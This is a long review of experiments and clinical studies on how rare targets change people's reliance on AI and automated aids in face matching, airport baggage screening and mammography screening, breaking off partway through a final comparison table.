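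An AI aid gives users another source of information about how common targets are. At 1% prevalence, the aid in the earlier examples would flag about 11% of cases. Users who believed every alarm would think targets were about eleven times as common as they are, and might search harder. Users who checked the alarms would find nearly all of them false and learn how rare targets are.

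## Does rarity change how people use AI advice? Identity checks and baggage screening

Critics of balanced tasks suggest that when targets are rare, people may start to ignore an AI's alarms and stop checking the cases it clears. A few experiments have combined AI advice with rare targets. In the identity-check experiments, people leaned towards accepting an identity when false ones were rare, but the AI made too few errors to show much about over-reliance. The evidence that people ignore alarms is stronger and comes from airport screeners.

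### Advice about faces

In a face-matching task, participants see two photographs and decide whether they show the same person, as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport. The target is a mismatch, because someone may be using another person's document. Answering "match" to a mismatch is therefore a miss, and a participant with a strict criterion leans towards answering "match".

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how uninformative verdicts affect people's judgement. Their 376 volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Some volunteers also saw a verdict on each pair, attributed to a computer or another person. The researchers labelled each pair "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the verdicts were unrelated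 to the truth.

The labels moved volunteers' ratings by about one step on the scale, whether volunteers thought the labels came from a computer or a person. Volunteers distinguished matches from mismatches equally well with and without labels, so the labels had changed their criterion, not their sensitivity. At a border, where an AI answers "match" for nearly every traveller, such an influence would nearly always push officers towards accepting the passport.

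People also reject a lot of good advice. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, reanalysed data from 101 people who judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with an AI's verdicts. Half of the pairs were mismatches. Participants were right on 75.8% of pairs alone and 85.0% with the AI, which was right on 97.6%. The average participant therefore made about 12.6 errors with advice, while the AI made only two, so at least 10.6 of the participant's errors came from rejecting correct verdicts.

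That total includes both rejected "match" verdicts, which would delay honest travellers, and rejected "mismatch" verdicts, which would let impostors through. At a border, people would have far more chances to make the first mistake than the second.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 participants whether two faces matched, both before and after they saw an AI's verdict. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Each participant judged 39 matches and 39 mismatches, and the AI was wrong about three of each. Advice improved accuracy most when participants had the least time, but they still did worse on average than the AI alone, and their accuracy fell when the AI was wrong.

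The real recognition system behind that AI had classified all 78 pairs correctly. The researchers created the six errors by reversing its output on pairs that were hardest for it to classify. This is a reasonable way to study how people respond to errors, but it makes the AI less reliable than the real system.

### Rare impostors and a faultless AI

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues instead used a real system's verdicts unchanged and made mismatches rare. They had good reason to expect rarity to matter, because Papesh and Goldinger had found in an earlier experiment without AI that people missed nearly half of the mismatches at 10% prevalence, compared with a quarter at 50%.

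The participants, all Londoners, judged 160 pairs of male faces that reflected the city's ethnic mix. Sixteen pairs were mismatches. The researchers told participants that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the AI had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", saw the AI's advice, and then rated the pair again.

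In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. In the next, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". The AI was right about every pair, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%.

Nobody did. Both kinds of advice improved sensitivity by about the same amount, but participants often overruled the AI. They had little reason to overrule it, since people in a pilot judged the average pair correctly only 64% of the time.

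People who saw only verdicts had a stronger bias towards "match" than people who saw scores, which leads to more misses. The bias appeared early in the experiment and levelled off about halfway through. People who saw scores changed their ratings less when the score was close to the threshold. The verdict-only group couldn't tell which verdicts were close calls, so they changed their ratings by similar amounts whether or not the score was near the threshold.

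Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing scores to officials who check identities. But they ran the two experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to see scores or verdicts, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. A third group of 111 people judged the same pairs without AI. They were more biased than the people who saw scores, but their bias did not differ reliably from that of the people who saw only verdicts. The scores may therefore have reduced a bias that rare mismatches produce even without AI, and the verdicts may not have added to it.

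The experiment measures under-reliance well, but it cannot measure over-reliance on AI errors because the AI made none. So we cannot tell whether people with scores would have caught more of the AI's misses.

Participants also had much better reason to trust a "mismatch" verdict than a border officer might have. Suppose the AI misjudges 0.1% of matches and 0.1% of mismatches. At 10% prevalence, about 99% of its "mismatch" verdicts would be right. If one traveller in 10,000 were an impostor, only about 9% would be right, so an officer who dismissed one would usually be correct.

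Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested similarity scores with an AI that did make errors. Their 75 participants saw a verdict on every pair and a score, shown as a percentage, beside it on half of them. The scores raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and only when the AI was right. They did not help people catch the AI's errors, even though the scores for wrong verdicts were mostly close to the threshold and could have warned them.

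This result weakens the case for scores, but the two studies presented the scores differently. Mueller and colleagues showed the score alone, so participants had to interpret it. Kokje and colleagues showed it next to a verdict and suspect the score mainly made the verdict look more convincing.

### Two impostors in 40 pairs

In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues varied prevalence directly. Seventy-eight people each judged three blocks of 40 pairs, one with 50% mismatches, one with 10% and one with 5%. Block order varied from person to person. Nobody told participants how common mismatches were or how accurate the AI was, and they received no feedback.

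Prevalence had no reliable effect on accuracy or on how much wrong advice reduced it. The researchers concluded that prevalence did not influence performance or reliance, although participants leaned towards "match" in the two blocks with rare mismatches. If correct, this conclusion would support using balanced tasks to study reliance. However, those two blocks contained very few mismatches, as the table shows. The table's last three rows are calculated from the numbers of right and wrong verdicts.

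| | 50% mismatches | 10% mismatches | 5% mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 20 | 36 | 38 |
| Mismatches | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Mismatches the AI called "match" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches the AI called "mismatch" | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of mismatches the AI found | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| AI's false-alarm rate | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Share of "mismatch" verdicts that were right | 95% | 60% | 33% |

Each of the two blocks with rare mismatches had only one pair of faces in which the AI missed an impostor, so testing 78 people doesn't show how people would respond to other such pairs. The confidence interval is therefore wide. Wrong advice at 10% prevalence could have reduced the odds of a right answer by anywhere from less than a third to eleven times as much as it did in the balanced block.

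The AI's detection rate also changed with prevalence. The researchers kept its overall accuracy at 37 out of 40 in each block, but it found 90% of the mismatches in the balanced block and only half in the 5% block. Even a clear difference in reliance could therefore have come from the AI's lower detection rate rather than from mismatches being rarer.

Overall accuracy was also a poor measure here, because answering "match" to every pair in the 5% block would have scored 95%, better than the AI. Twenty-nine participants beat the AI in that block, compared with 13 in the balanced one, but some may have done so simply by answering "match" more often.

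The researchers also compared matches with mismatches, and their model's coefficients imply that a typical participant missed about 13% of mismatches at 50% prevalence, 36% at 10% and 13% at 5%. The increase at 10% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). If rarity caused it, we would expect the miss rate to be at least as high at 5%. More likely, some of the four mismatches in the 10% block were hard to spot. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of prevalence from the difficulty of the pairs, because each block always contained the same faces.

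Part of the apparent shift in criterion may come from how c is calculated. With two mismatches, a participant's hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and researchers have to adjust rates of 0% and 100% before calculating c. Mueller and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of pairs of that kind.

Suppose someone answers every pair correctly. In the balanced block, the correction gives a hit rate of 97.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so c is 0. In the 5% block, the same perfect performance gives a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. Then

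c = −½ × [z(0.75) + z(0.013)] = −½ × (0.67 − 2.22) = 0.77

The participant appears to have a strong bias towards "match" despite making no errors. Another common correction, which adds half a response to each count, gives 0.63. Many of the participants were close to perfect, so this could account for much of the reported shift. It probably does not account for all of it, since several studies without AI also found that people lean towards "match" when mismatches are rare.

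Kokje and colleagues suggest that feedback explains why Papesh and Goldinger found more misses when mismatches were rare. Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right. This experiment and two earlier ones that found no effect on accuracy did not give that feedback. The explanation would fit the evidence that feedback makes people less willing to report rare targets. But with so few mismatches, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate rise in misses.

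### An AI trained on the wrong prevalence

An AI can also learn the wrong prevalence. Developers often train a system on data in which a rare disease is common, and it may then report the disease too often. von Felten and colleagues studied how people respond to such a system. They trained two models. The first used equal numbers of patients with colds, influenza and dengue fever. For the second, they removed 95% of the cold and influenza cases, so about 90% of the remaining cases were dengue.

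Each participant judged 60 fictitious patients with each model, before and after seeing its advice. The researchers told them that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases reported. To make the models comparable, the researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each.

| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers changed after right advice | 55% | 12% |
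| Right first answers kept after wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Participants therefore became better at rejecting wrong advice from the model trained mostly on dengue, but they also rejected nearly all of its correct advice. The researchers interpret this as under-reliance and suggest that people stop trusting an AI once they notice a systematic bias. This looks like what critics of balanced tasks predict, that users learn to dismiss an alarm because it sounds too often.

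But some of those rejections may have been sensible. The patients came from a synthetic dataset with equal numbers of the three diseases, so dengue was common among the cases even though participants were told it was very rare. A person who believed the instructions should have doubted most "dengue" diagnoses, including the correct ones. The researchers counted each rejection of a correct diagnosis as under-reliance.

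Participants were still more likely to choose dengue after advice from the model trained mostly on dengue, and over time they chose it more often even before seeing the advice. They may have begun to neglect the base rate they were given, as the researchers argue. They may also have learned from the cases that dengue was more common than the instructions implied, although nobody told them which answers were right.

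With 46 participants and advice that was wrong half the time, the experiment gives little idea of how large the effect would be with a working diagnostic tool. It also kept disease prevalence fixed, so it cannot show what happens when the targets themselves become rarer.

### Alarms that screeners ignore

Baggage screening is a more direct test of whether false alarms make people ignore true ones. Many airports now use software that marks possible explosives in the X-ray image. It can mark bombs that a screener would overlook, but this helps only if the screener takes its alarms seriously.

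Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 airport screeners a simulated screening task with several versions of detection software that differed in accuracy, sensitivity and the share of alarms that were correct. Versions with higher sensitivity helped a lot where screeners did poorly on their own, but the software helped little where they already did well.

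The researchers also measured compliance, which Huegli (2021), in a summary for a security newsletter, defines as the degree to which people act on an alarm. Compliance fell as the share of correct alarms fell, a pattern human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. One version of the system raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, so only 30% of its alarms were correct, and screeners ignored about half of the true alarms.

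Ignoring those alarms would be hard to justify. If 30% of alarms are right, a screener who hasn't yet looked at the image should open the bag whenever a miss is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless search. A missed bomb is vastly worse than that, so a screener would need very strong evidence from the image before clearing the bag. Yet screeners cleared half of the flagged bags that did contain explosives.

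The software's alarms would be less reliable at a real checkpoint, where explosives are rarer. If the software found between 80% and 100% of the explosives, then its false-alarm rate and the 30% figure imply that about 8–10% of the bags contained explosives. At 1% prevalence, only 4–5% of the same software's alarms would be correct. Screeners might then ignore even more of the correct alarms.

That prediction goes beyond the experiment, in which the researchers reduced the share of correct alarms by changing the software, not by making explosives rarer. Screeners may respond the same way to both changes, because both produce a long run of false alarms. But rarity also changes how likely a bag is to contain a bomb before any alarm sounds, and how long screeners search. An experiment would have to vary the software and the prevalence of explosives separately to find out whether the effects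 are the same.

Hügli and colleagues advise airports to give screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are right. When targets are rare, this would be the case with almost any software. If 1% of bags contained a target, an aid that found 90% of targets would need a false-alarm rate below 0.9% for half of its alarms to be right. A simple instruction would be to open every bag that triggers an alarm, but this would take the decision away from the screener and require the airport to search many harmless bags.

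Alarms can also distract screeners from other threats. When explosives-detection software marks a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife, screeners miss more knives than when it marks nothing. An experiment on explosives alone would not reveal this effect.

Most of these problems are harder to see when targets are common. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 certified screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives, which appeared in half of the images. Half of the participants could use an aid that flagged possible targets and, on request, drew a frame around them. The aid was right 75% of the time. It never missed a bag with a weapon, but it raised false alarms and sometimes marked the wrong object.

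The aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners'. Yet the screeners agreed with both its alarms and its "no target" verdicts more often than the students did. The researchers suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions. It may also have hardly influenced them, since skilled screeners would often agree with an aid that was usually right even if they ignored it. Participants gave no first answer that would show whether the aid changed their decisions.

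The researchers justify the 50% prevalence by arguing that changing it would affect response bias but not detection performance. This is a fair defence of their d′ measurements, but it does not extend to compliance, which is the share of alarms after which a participant answers that the bag is not OK. A person who demands more evidence before giving that answer will comply less often, even if their d′ stays the same.

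Another experiment, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), tested more detailed alarms. Students searched X-ray images for weapons, which appeared in 30% of the images, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. A simple version of the aid labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". A likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the aid was less certain.

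With the simple alarm, students using the 90% accurate aid reached a slightly higher d′ than the aid alone. With the likelihood alarm, they reached only 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56. The extra information seems to have made a good aid less useful. But there were only six students at each level of accuracy, and Zhou excluded a participant for performing worse than the aid, which could make people look better at using advice than they are.

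This table compares the three experiments. The last column assumes that the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same when targets become rare. The false-alarm rate for the aid in the second row assumes that false alarms and wrongly placed marks each affected one image in eight.

| Aid | Prevalence | Targets that triggered an alarm | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms right at 1% prevalence |
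|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hügli and colleagues, version with many false alarms | 8–10% (estimated) | 80–100% (assumed) | 20% | 30% | 4–5% |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 50% | 100% | 25% | 80% | 4% |
| Zhou, most accurate aid | 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% | 8% |

Participants in the last two experiments could benefit from following most alarms. At 1% prevalence, more than nine in ten alarms from the same aids would be false. The screeners whose software gave many false alarms came closest to those conditions, and they are also the ones known to have ignored many true alarms.

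Rarity would also change what the graded messages mean. The next table uses the expected frequencies for Zhou's most accurate aid.

| Message | Bags with a weapon at 30% prevalence | Bags with a weapon at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 89% | 16% |
| Warning | 43% | 1.7% |
| Possible safe | 22% | 0.7% |
| Safe | 2% | 0.04% |

When 30% of bags contain a weapon, nearly half of the bags marked "Warning" contain one. When only 1% do, a bag marked "Warning" is only slightly more likely than average to contain a weapon, and "Danger" is wrong five times out of six. If an airport adopted the messages without adjusting them, its screeners would learn that both words overstate the risk.

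### "Clear" verdicts that people stop checking

The second habit, no longer checking what the AI has cleared, is harder to study because it does harm only when the AI misses a target. If an AI missed 0.1% of mismatched face pairs, and 10% of the pairs in a study were mismatched, a researcher would need about 10,000 pairs to expect one miss.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* uses a model of visual search to predict that people will give up an unsuccessful search sooner when an aid is available. This would save time with most bags. But low prevalence already makes people give up sooner, and if an aid shortens the search further, screeners might miss more of the weapons that the aid had missed.

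Kokje and colleagues describe an early face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first completed a round where every AI verdict was right and received feedback on their performance. Participants then relied on the AI more and made more errors when its later verdicts were wrong. Even those told to ignore the verdicts were more accurate when the verdicts were right.

Critics of balanced tasks would expect this pattern from people who work with a reliable AI for months. The experiment also had rare mismatches, but its AI was unrealistically inaccurate overall. Hua and colleagues report that it was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. A person who has seen a faultless round may respond differently to an AI that fails once a month than to one that suddenly fails often. Feedback may also have increased participants' trust by confirming that the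 AI was right, whereas a border officer who accepts a false passport seldom finds out.

The screening experiments add little on this point. The aid Chavaillaz and colleagues used never missed a weapon, so participants were always right to accept "no target". The students in Zhou's experiment did see wrong "Safe" verdicts, but the analysis combined their responses to right and wrong verdicts into a single d′, so it does not show how often they found a weapon the aid had missed.

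The students' comments in interviews suggest that they would check less as the aid improved. Those whose aid was 70% accurate said they felt compelled to check every "Safe" image carefully, while those with the 90% accurate aid were willing to follow its advice. They also gave their highest ratings to a third version, which hid the images it judged "Safe" so they only had to check the rest, though most of the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

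That version would hide 10% of the weapons. In 10,000 bags at 1% prevalence, it would clear 8,920, including ten that contain a weapon. Screeners could not catch these misses or learn from them that their trust was misplaced.

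## Do enriched reading tests predict the clinic? Medical imaging

Research on mammograms offers more evidence about what people do when an aid misses a rare target, and it lets us check some laboratory findings against practice. Psychologists at the University of Warwick have shown volunteers thousands of mammograms with an aid that regularly misses cancers. Radiologists have read the same cases both at work and in a test, and large studies have compared screening with and without software.

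### A box that volunteers came to depend on

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) tested people with no medical training. The researchers pasted a cancer onto normal mammograms so that it was easy to recognise once a person looked at it. Twenty-four volunteers searched 80 images at 50% prevalence and 1,000 at 2%. They knew the prevalence but received no feedback. After correcting any accidental responses, they missed 0.7% of the cancers at 50% prevalence and 10.2% at 2%.

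Another 24 volunteers did the task with simulated CAD software, which drew a red box on suspicious areas. The box enclosed 60% of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place for 20%, and was missing for the other 20%. Boxes also appeared on 24% of the harmless images. This time the volunteers judged 200 images at 50% prevalence and 5,000 at 2%. The row for all cancers is calculated from the three above it.

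| | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| All cancers, with the aid | 0.9% | 11.5% |
| All cancers, without the aid (first group) | 0.7% | 10.2% |

The low-prevalence effect persisted with the aid. Volunteers found nearly all the cancers that the aid had boxed, but when cancers were rare they missed a quarter of those it had not boxed, significantly more than the first group missed with no aid. Overall, the aid's help and harm roughly cancelled out.

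A balanced experiment would have hidden most of the harm. At 50% prevalence, volunteers with the aid missed one percentage point more of the cancers it left unboxed than volunteers without it did. At 2% prevalence, the gap was almost 16 points. This is the clearest sign so far that people check an aid's work less carefully when targets are rare, as critics of balanced tasks expect.

The volunteers had less reason to check images without a box when cancers were rare. At 2% prevalence, 20 of these 3,750 images contained a cancer, or about one in 190, compared with 20 of 96, or about one in five, in the balanced condition. Volunteers also dismissed harmless images without a box faster at 2% prevalence, taking 0.67 seconds on average, down from 0.87 seconds in the balanced condition.

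The volunteers did not ignore the boxes, however. At 2% prevalence, fewer than 5% of the boxes enclosed a cancer, yet volunteers missed only 5.6% of the boxed cancers. A box showed them where to look, and the pasted cancer was unmistakable once seen. The airport screeners described earlier ignored far more true alarms, perhaps because those alarms were harder to check.

That ease also limits what we can learn about radiologists from the experiment. Wolfe describes a traditional classification, based on eye tracking, that divides radiologists' misses into three types of roughly equal size: targets they never look at, targets they look at only briefly, and targets they study but decide are harmless. The volunteers' task mostly tested the first type. The aid was also not the only difference between the two groups, because the group with boxes judged five times as many low-prevalence images.

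### When the low-prevalence effect disappeared

Because radiologists do not look for one particular cancer, Kunar and colleagues repeated the work with four cancerous and four benign masses. In the low-prevalence condition, 2% of the images showed cancers and another 2% showed benign masses. Twenty-four volunteers worked without the aid and another 24 worked with it. The figures for the aided group are averages weighted by how often each kind of image appeared.

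| | Half the images contain a mass | 4% contain a mass |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed without the aid | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Cancers missed with the aid | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| False alarms without the aid | 11% | 13% |
| False alarms with the aid | 32% | 36% |

With the aid, the rarity of cancers no longer had a reliable effect on misses. Taken alone, the miss rates suggest that the aid halved misses when cancers were rare and did not reduce them in the balanced condition. If so, a balanced test would have understated the aid's value, which is the opposite of the result with a single cancer.

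But the volunteers with the aid also raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Their d′, calculated from these averages, was lower than the unaided group's at both prevalences. They seem to have found more of the rare cancers because they were more willing to answer "present", not because they were better at telling masses from healthy tissue.

The group with the aid may also have been unusual. In another experiment with only the balanced condition, false alarms were about a quarter as common. With 24 people in each group, a few who answered "present" very readily could have hidden the low-prevalence effect. It therefore remains unclear from the two pairs of experiments whether an aid removes that effect, but in both pairs, volunteers missed far more of the cancers that the aid failed to box.

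### Delaying the advice, warning about it and replacing the box

Three later studies tested whether presenting the aid's output differently could keep its benefits and reduce the harm. All three used volunteers, images with cancers pasted into them, and an aid that missed many of those cancers.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) varied when the boxes appeared. Ten percent of the images contained cancer. In one experiment, volunteers could ask to see the boxes after giving a first answer, but did so on only 34% of the images. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared immediately (32% versus 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%). Kunar discarded 14% of the data from this experiment because of implausible response times, so some volunteers were probably rushing.

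In the other experiment, volunteers always gave a first answer before the aid's boxes appeared, then confirmed or changed it. They missed 21% of the cancers this way and 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, with no reliable difference in false alarms. Kunar recommends this order for clinics, and American rules already require radiologists to read the image alone first.

The advantage of showing the boxes later depends on how often the aid fails. When the box enclosed the cancer, volunteers missed 11% of cancers if the box appeared later and only 6% if it appeared immediately. Waiting helped overall because the aid failed to enclose 40% of the cancers. If the miss rates for each kind of image stayed the same, showing the boxes immediately would work better for any aid that correctly boxed more than roughly 75–85% of cancers, with the exact figure depending on how Kunar averaged the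 overall miss rates. People would probably change how they searched if the aid improved, so the calculation shows only that the recommendation to wait may not apply to better software.

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told one group about the benefits of the aid and another about its dangers, with 40 people in each experiment. A mild warning made no difference. They also tested a stronger warning, telling volunteers that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them.

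At 50% prevalence, volunteers who received the strong warning missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over misplaced boxes. At 10% prevalence, the warning still reduced false alarms but had no reliable effect on misses. A hospital that relied only on the 50% experiment would expect the warning to prevent missed cancers at 10% prevalence too.

This comparison needs some caution because the reduction in misses at 50% prevalence was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the evidence for it was only anecdotal in Kunar and Watson's own Bayesian analysis. The study also did not directly test whether the warning worked better at one prevalence than at the other. An employer who buys an aid is unlikely to tell staff to ignore it, and even volunteers told to do so still followed the boxes to some extent.

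A box might mislead people because it catches the eye. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, therefore replaced it with a written message beside the image. Cancer appeared in 30 of the 300 images (10%), and the aid flagged 20 of these and 90 of the 270 harmless images. The study divided 152 volunteers into four groups. Some groups saw the message "Cancer Present" and others saw "Cancer Likely". Half of the groups saw a message only with flagged images, while the other half also saw a message with the remaining images, saying that cancer was absent or not likely.

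Across the four groups, volunteers still over-relied on the aid. They missed more of the cancers it had not flagged and raised more false alarms on images it had wrongly flagged. The difference in misses was larger when every image carried a message, so an explicit "absent" seems to discourage searching more than silence does. However, no group worked without the aid, so there was no baseline for comparison.

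Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared on suspicious images and the others had no message. False alarms did not differ reliably between the groups. Volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the cancers the aid had flagged than of those it had not. This result remains unexplained, but each person saw only ten unflagged cancers, so some odd results are to be expected.

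The Warwick studies assume that trained and untrained people search in broadly the same way. Kunar and Watson cite some support for this in a study by Zheng and colleagues, in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in areas the software had not marked. But they also cite evidence that experienced radiologists depend less on such marks. The results from volunteers may therefore show the direction of an effect better than its size.

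### Known cancers in routine reading

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether rarity affects radiologists at work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, the clinical study mentioned earlier, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an American hospital.

The team spread the cases over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case as it came up. Each case went to only one radiologist. The computer identified a case as a test only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

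| | Routine work, about 1% prevalence | Test session, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Harmless cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. At work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The pattern stayed the same when the team looked only at the six radiologists who took part in both phases, and when it left out cases a reader had already seen at work.

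Both phases used CAD marks, so the low-prevalence effect in this study appeared despite an aid, as it did in Kunar and colleagues' experiment with one kind of cancer. Evans and colleagues did not report how often the software had marked the cancers that the radiologists missed, so we cannot tell from this study whether over-reliance contributed.

A change in criterion explains only part of the result. The figures in the table imply a d′ of about 1.79 in the test session and 1.37 at work. If the radiologists had only become stricter, they would have missed 17% of the cancers at work, given their false-alarm rate of 20% there, but they missed 30%. A rate based on 50 cancers has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so chance could just about explain the gap. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly at work. Interruptions, tiredness or other features of a working day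 could have had the same effect.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two phases differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is at risk. The team also could not have raised prevalence to 50% in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

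The cases were also harder than usual. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless test cases at work, whereas Kunar and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 9.3% for American screening. Some of the cancers came from mammograms that another radiologist had originally read as normal. The comparison with the test session is still fair because both used the same cases.

Suppose that 35 of 10,000 women have cancer and that the error rates in the table apply to all of them. If radiologists read at work as they did in the test, they would find about six more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women, or roughly 110 for each extra cancer. Whether patients would be better off depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall.

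### The laboratory effect

Evans and colleagues' result does not always hold. In an earlier study by Gur and colleagues, radiologists looked worse in an enriched test than in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists each reread an enriched set of mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with an enriched common set that all nine read. The researchers compared the laboratory ratings with the original clinical decisions.

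On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic. An enriched test of this kind would have made them look less accurate and less consistent than they were at work.

The choice of cases may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Researchers often know that an old mammogram shows cancer because the radiologist who first read it flagged it. If many of the cancers in Gur and colleagues' set were found this way, the comparison favored the clinical readings, because radiologists had already caught those cancers in the clinic. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting cancers whose diagnosis did not depend on the readings they were testing. Their study is therefore better suited to measuring misses, but it included far fewer clinical readings.

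The studies also measured different things. A radiologist can miss more cancers in the clinic and still perform better overall if false alarms fall enough. Gur's earlier experiment found that the area under the ROC curve did not change with prevalence, but that experiment took place entirely in the laboratory. The later result suggests that being in a study can affect performance even if prevalence does not. No single correction would convert enriched-test results into clinical ones, because the two studies found differences in opposite directions.

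### Early software disappointed

CAD for mammography reached American clinics in the late 1990s, and Kunar puts American spending on CAD at over $400 million a year. Researchers typically test such software on enriched sets, according to Kunar.

Two large studies then examined the software's effects in practice. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton and colleagues analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American screening centres, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. With CAD, radiologists wrongly recalled 12.8% of women without cancer, up from 9.8%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate barely changed, at 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 4.15 without.

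In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman and colleagues studied newer, digital mammography, using about 626,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD, and the software did not meaningfully reduce false alarms. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it found a smaller share of cancers when using CAD.

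Kunar and colleagues' first experiment with an aid suggests one explanation for the flat results. Radiologists may find more of the cancers that the software marks and fewer of those it leaves unmarked, which could keep the total the same. Such over-reliance would also fit the lower detection among radiologists who worked both with and without the software. But neither study was a randomised trial, and radiologists may instead have learned to disregard marks that were usually wrong. We cannot tell from the flat results which of these happened.

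Early CAD had some success. Kunar and colleagues report that in CADET II, a British randomised trial, one reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers without it. The software replaced a second reader in that trial, whereas in the American studies it assisted someone who would have read alone anyway.

### Recent AI found more cancers

Results with newer AI are much better. The largest randomised trial is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas in high-risk examinations.

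Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the standard group. They recalled 2.1% of women, compared with 1.9%, and did 44% fewer readings in total.

Some of the extra cancers found in screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not show that radiologists miss fewer dangerous ones. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but it did not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

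Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers), while radiologists without AI detected 73.8%. In both groups, about 98.5% of women without cancer avoided a false alarm.

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) reported on about 463,000 women and 119 radiologists in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every examination and could choose whether to use the AI. The AI labelled some examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. Like the delayed boxes in Kunar's experiment, the alert came after a first judgement.

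Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, but radiologists' choices about when to use it could still have influenced the result. The 2025 report did not include interval cancers.

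| | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with software | Recalls, without and with software |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, United States | 4.15 and 4.20 | 9.8% and 12.8% of women without cancer |
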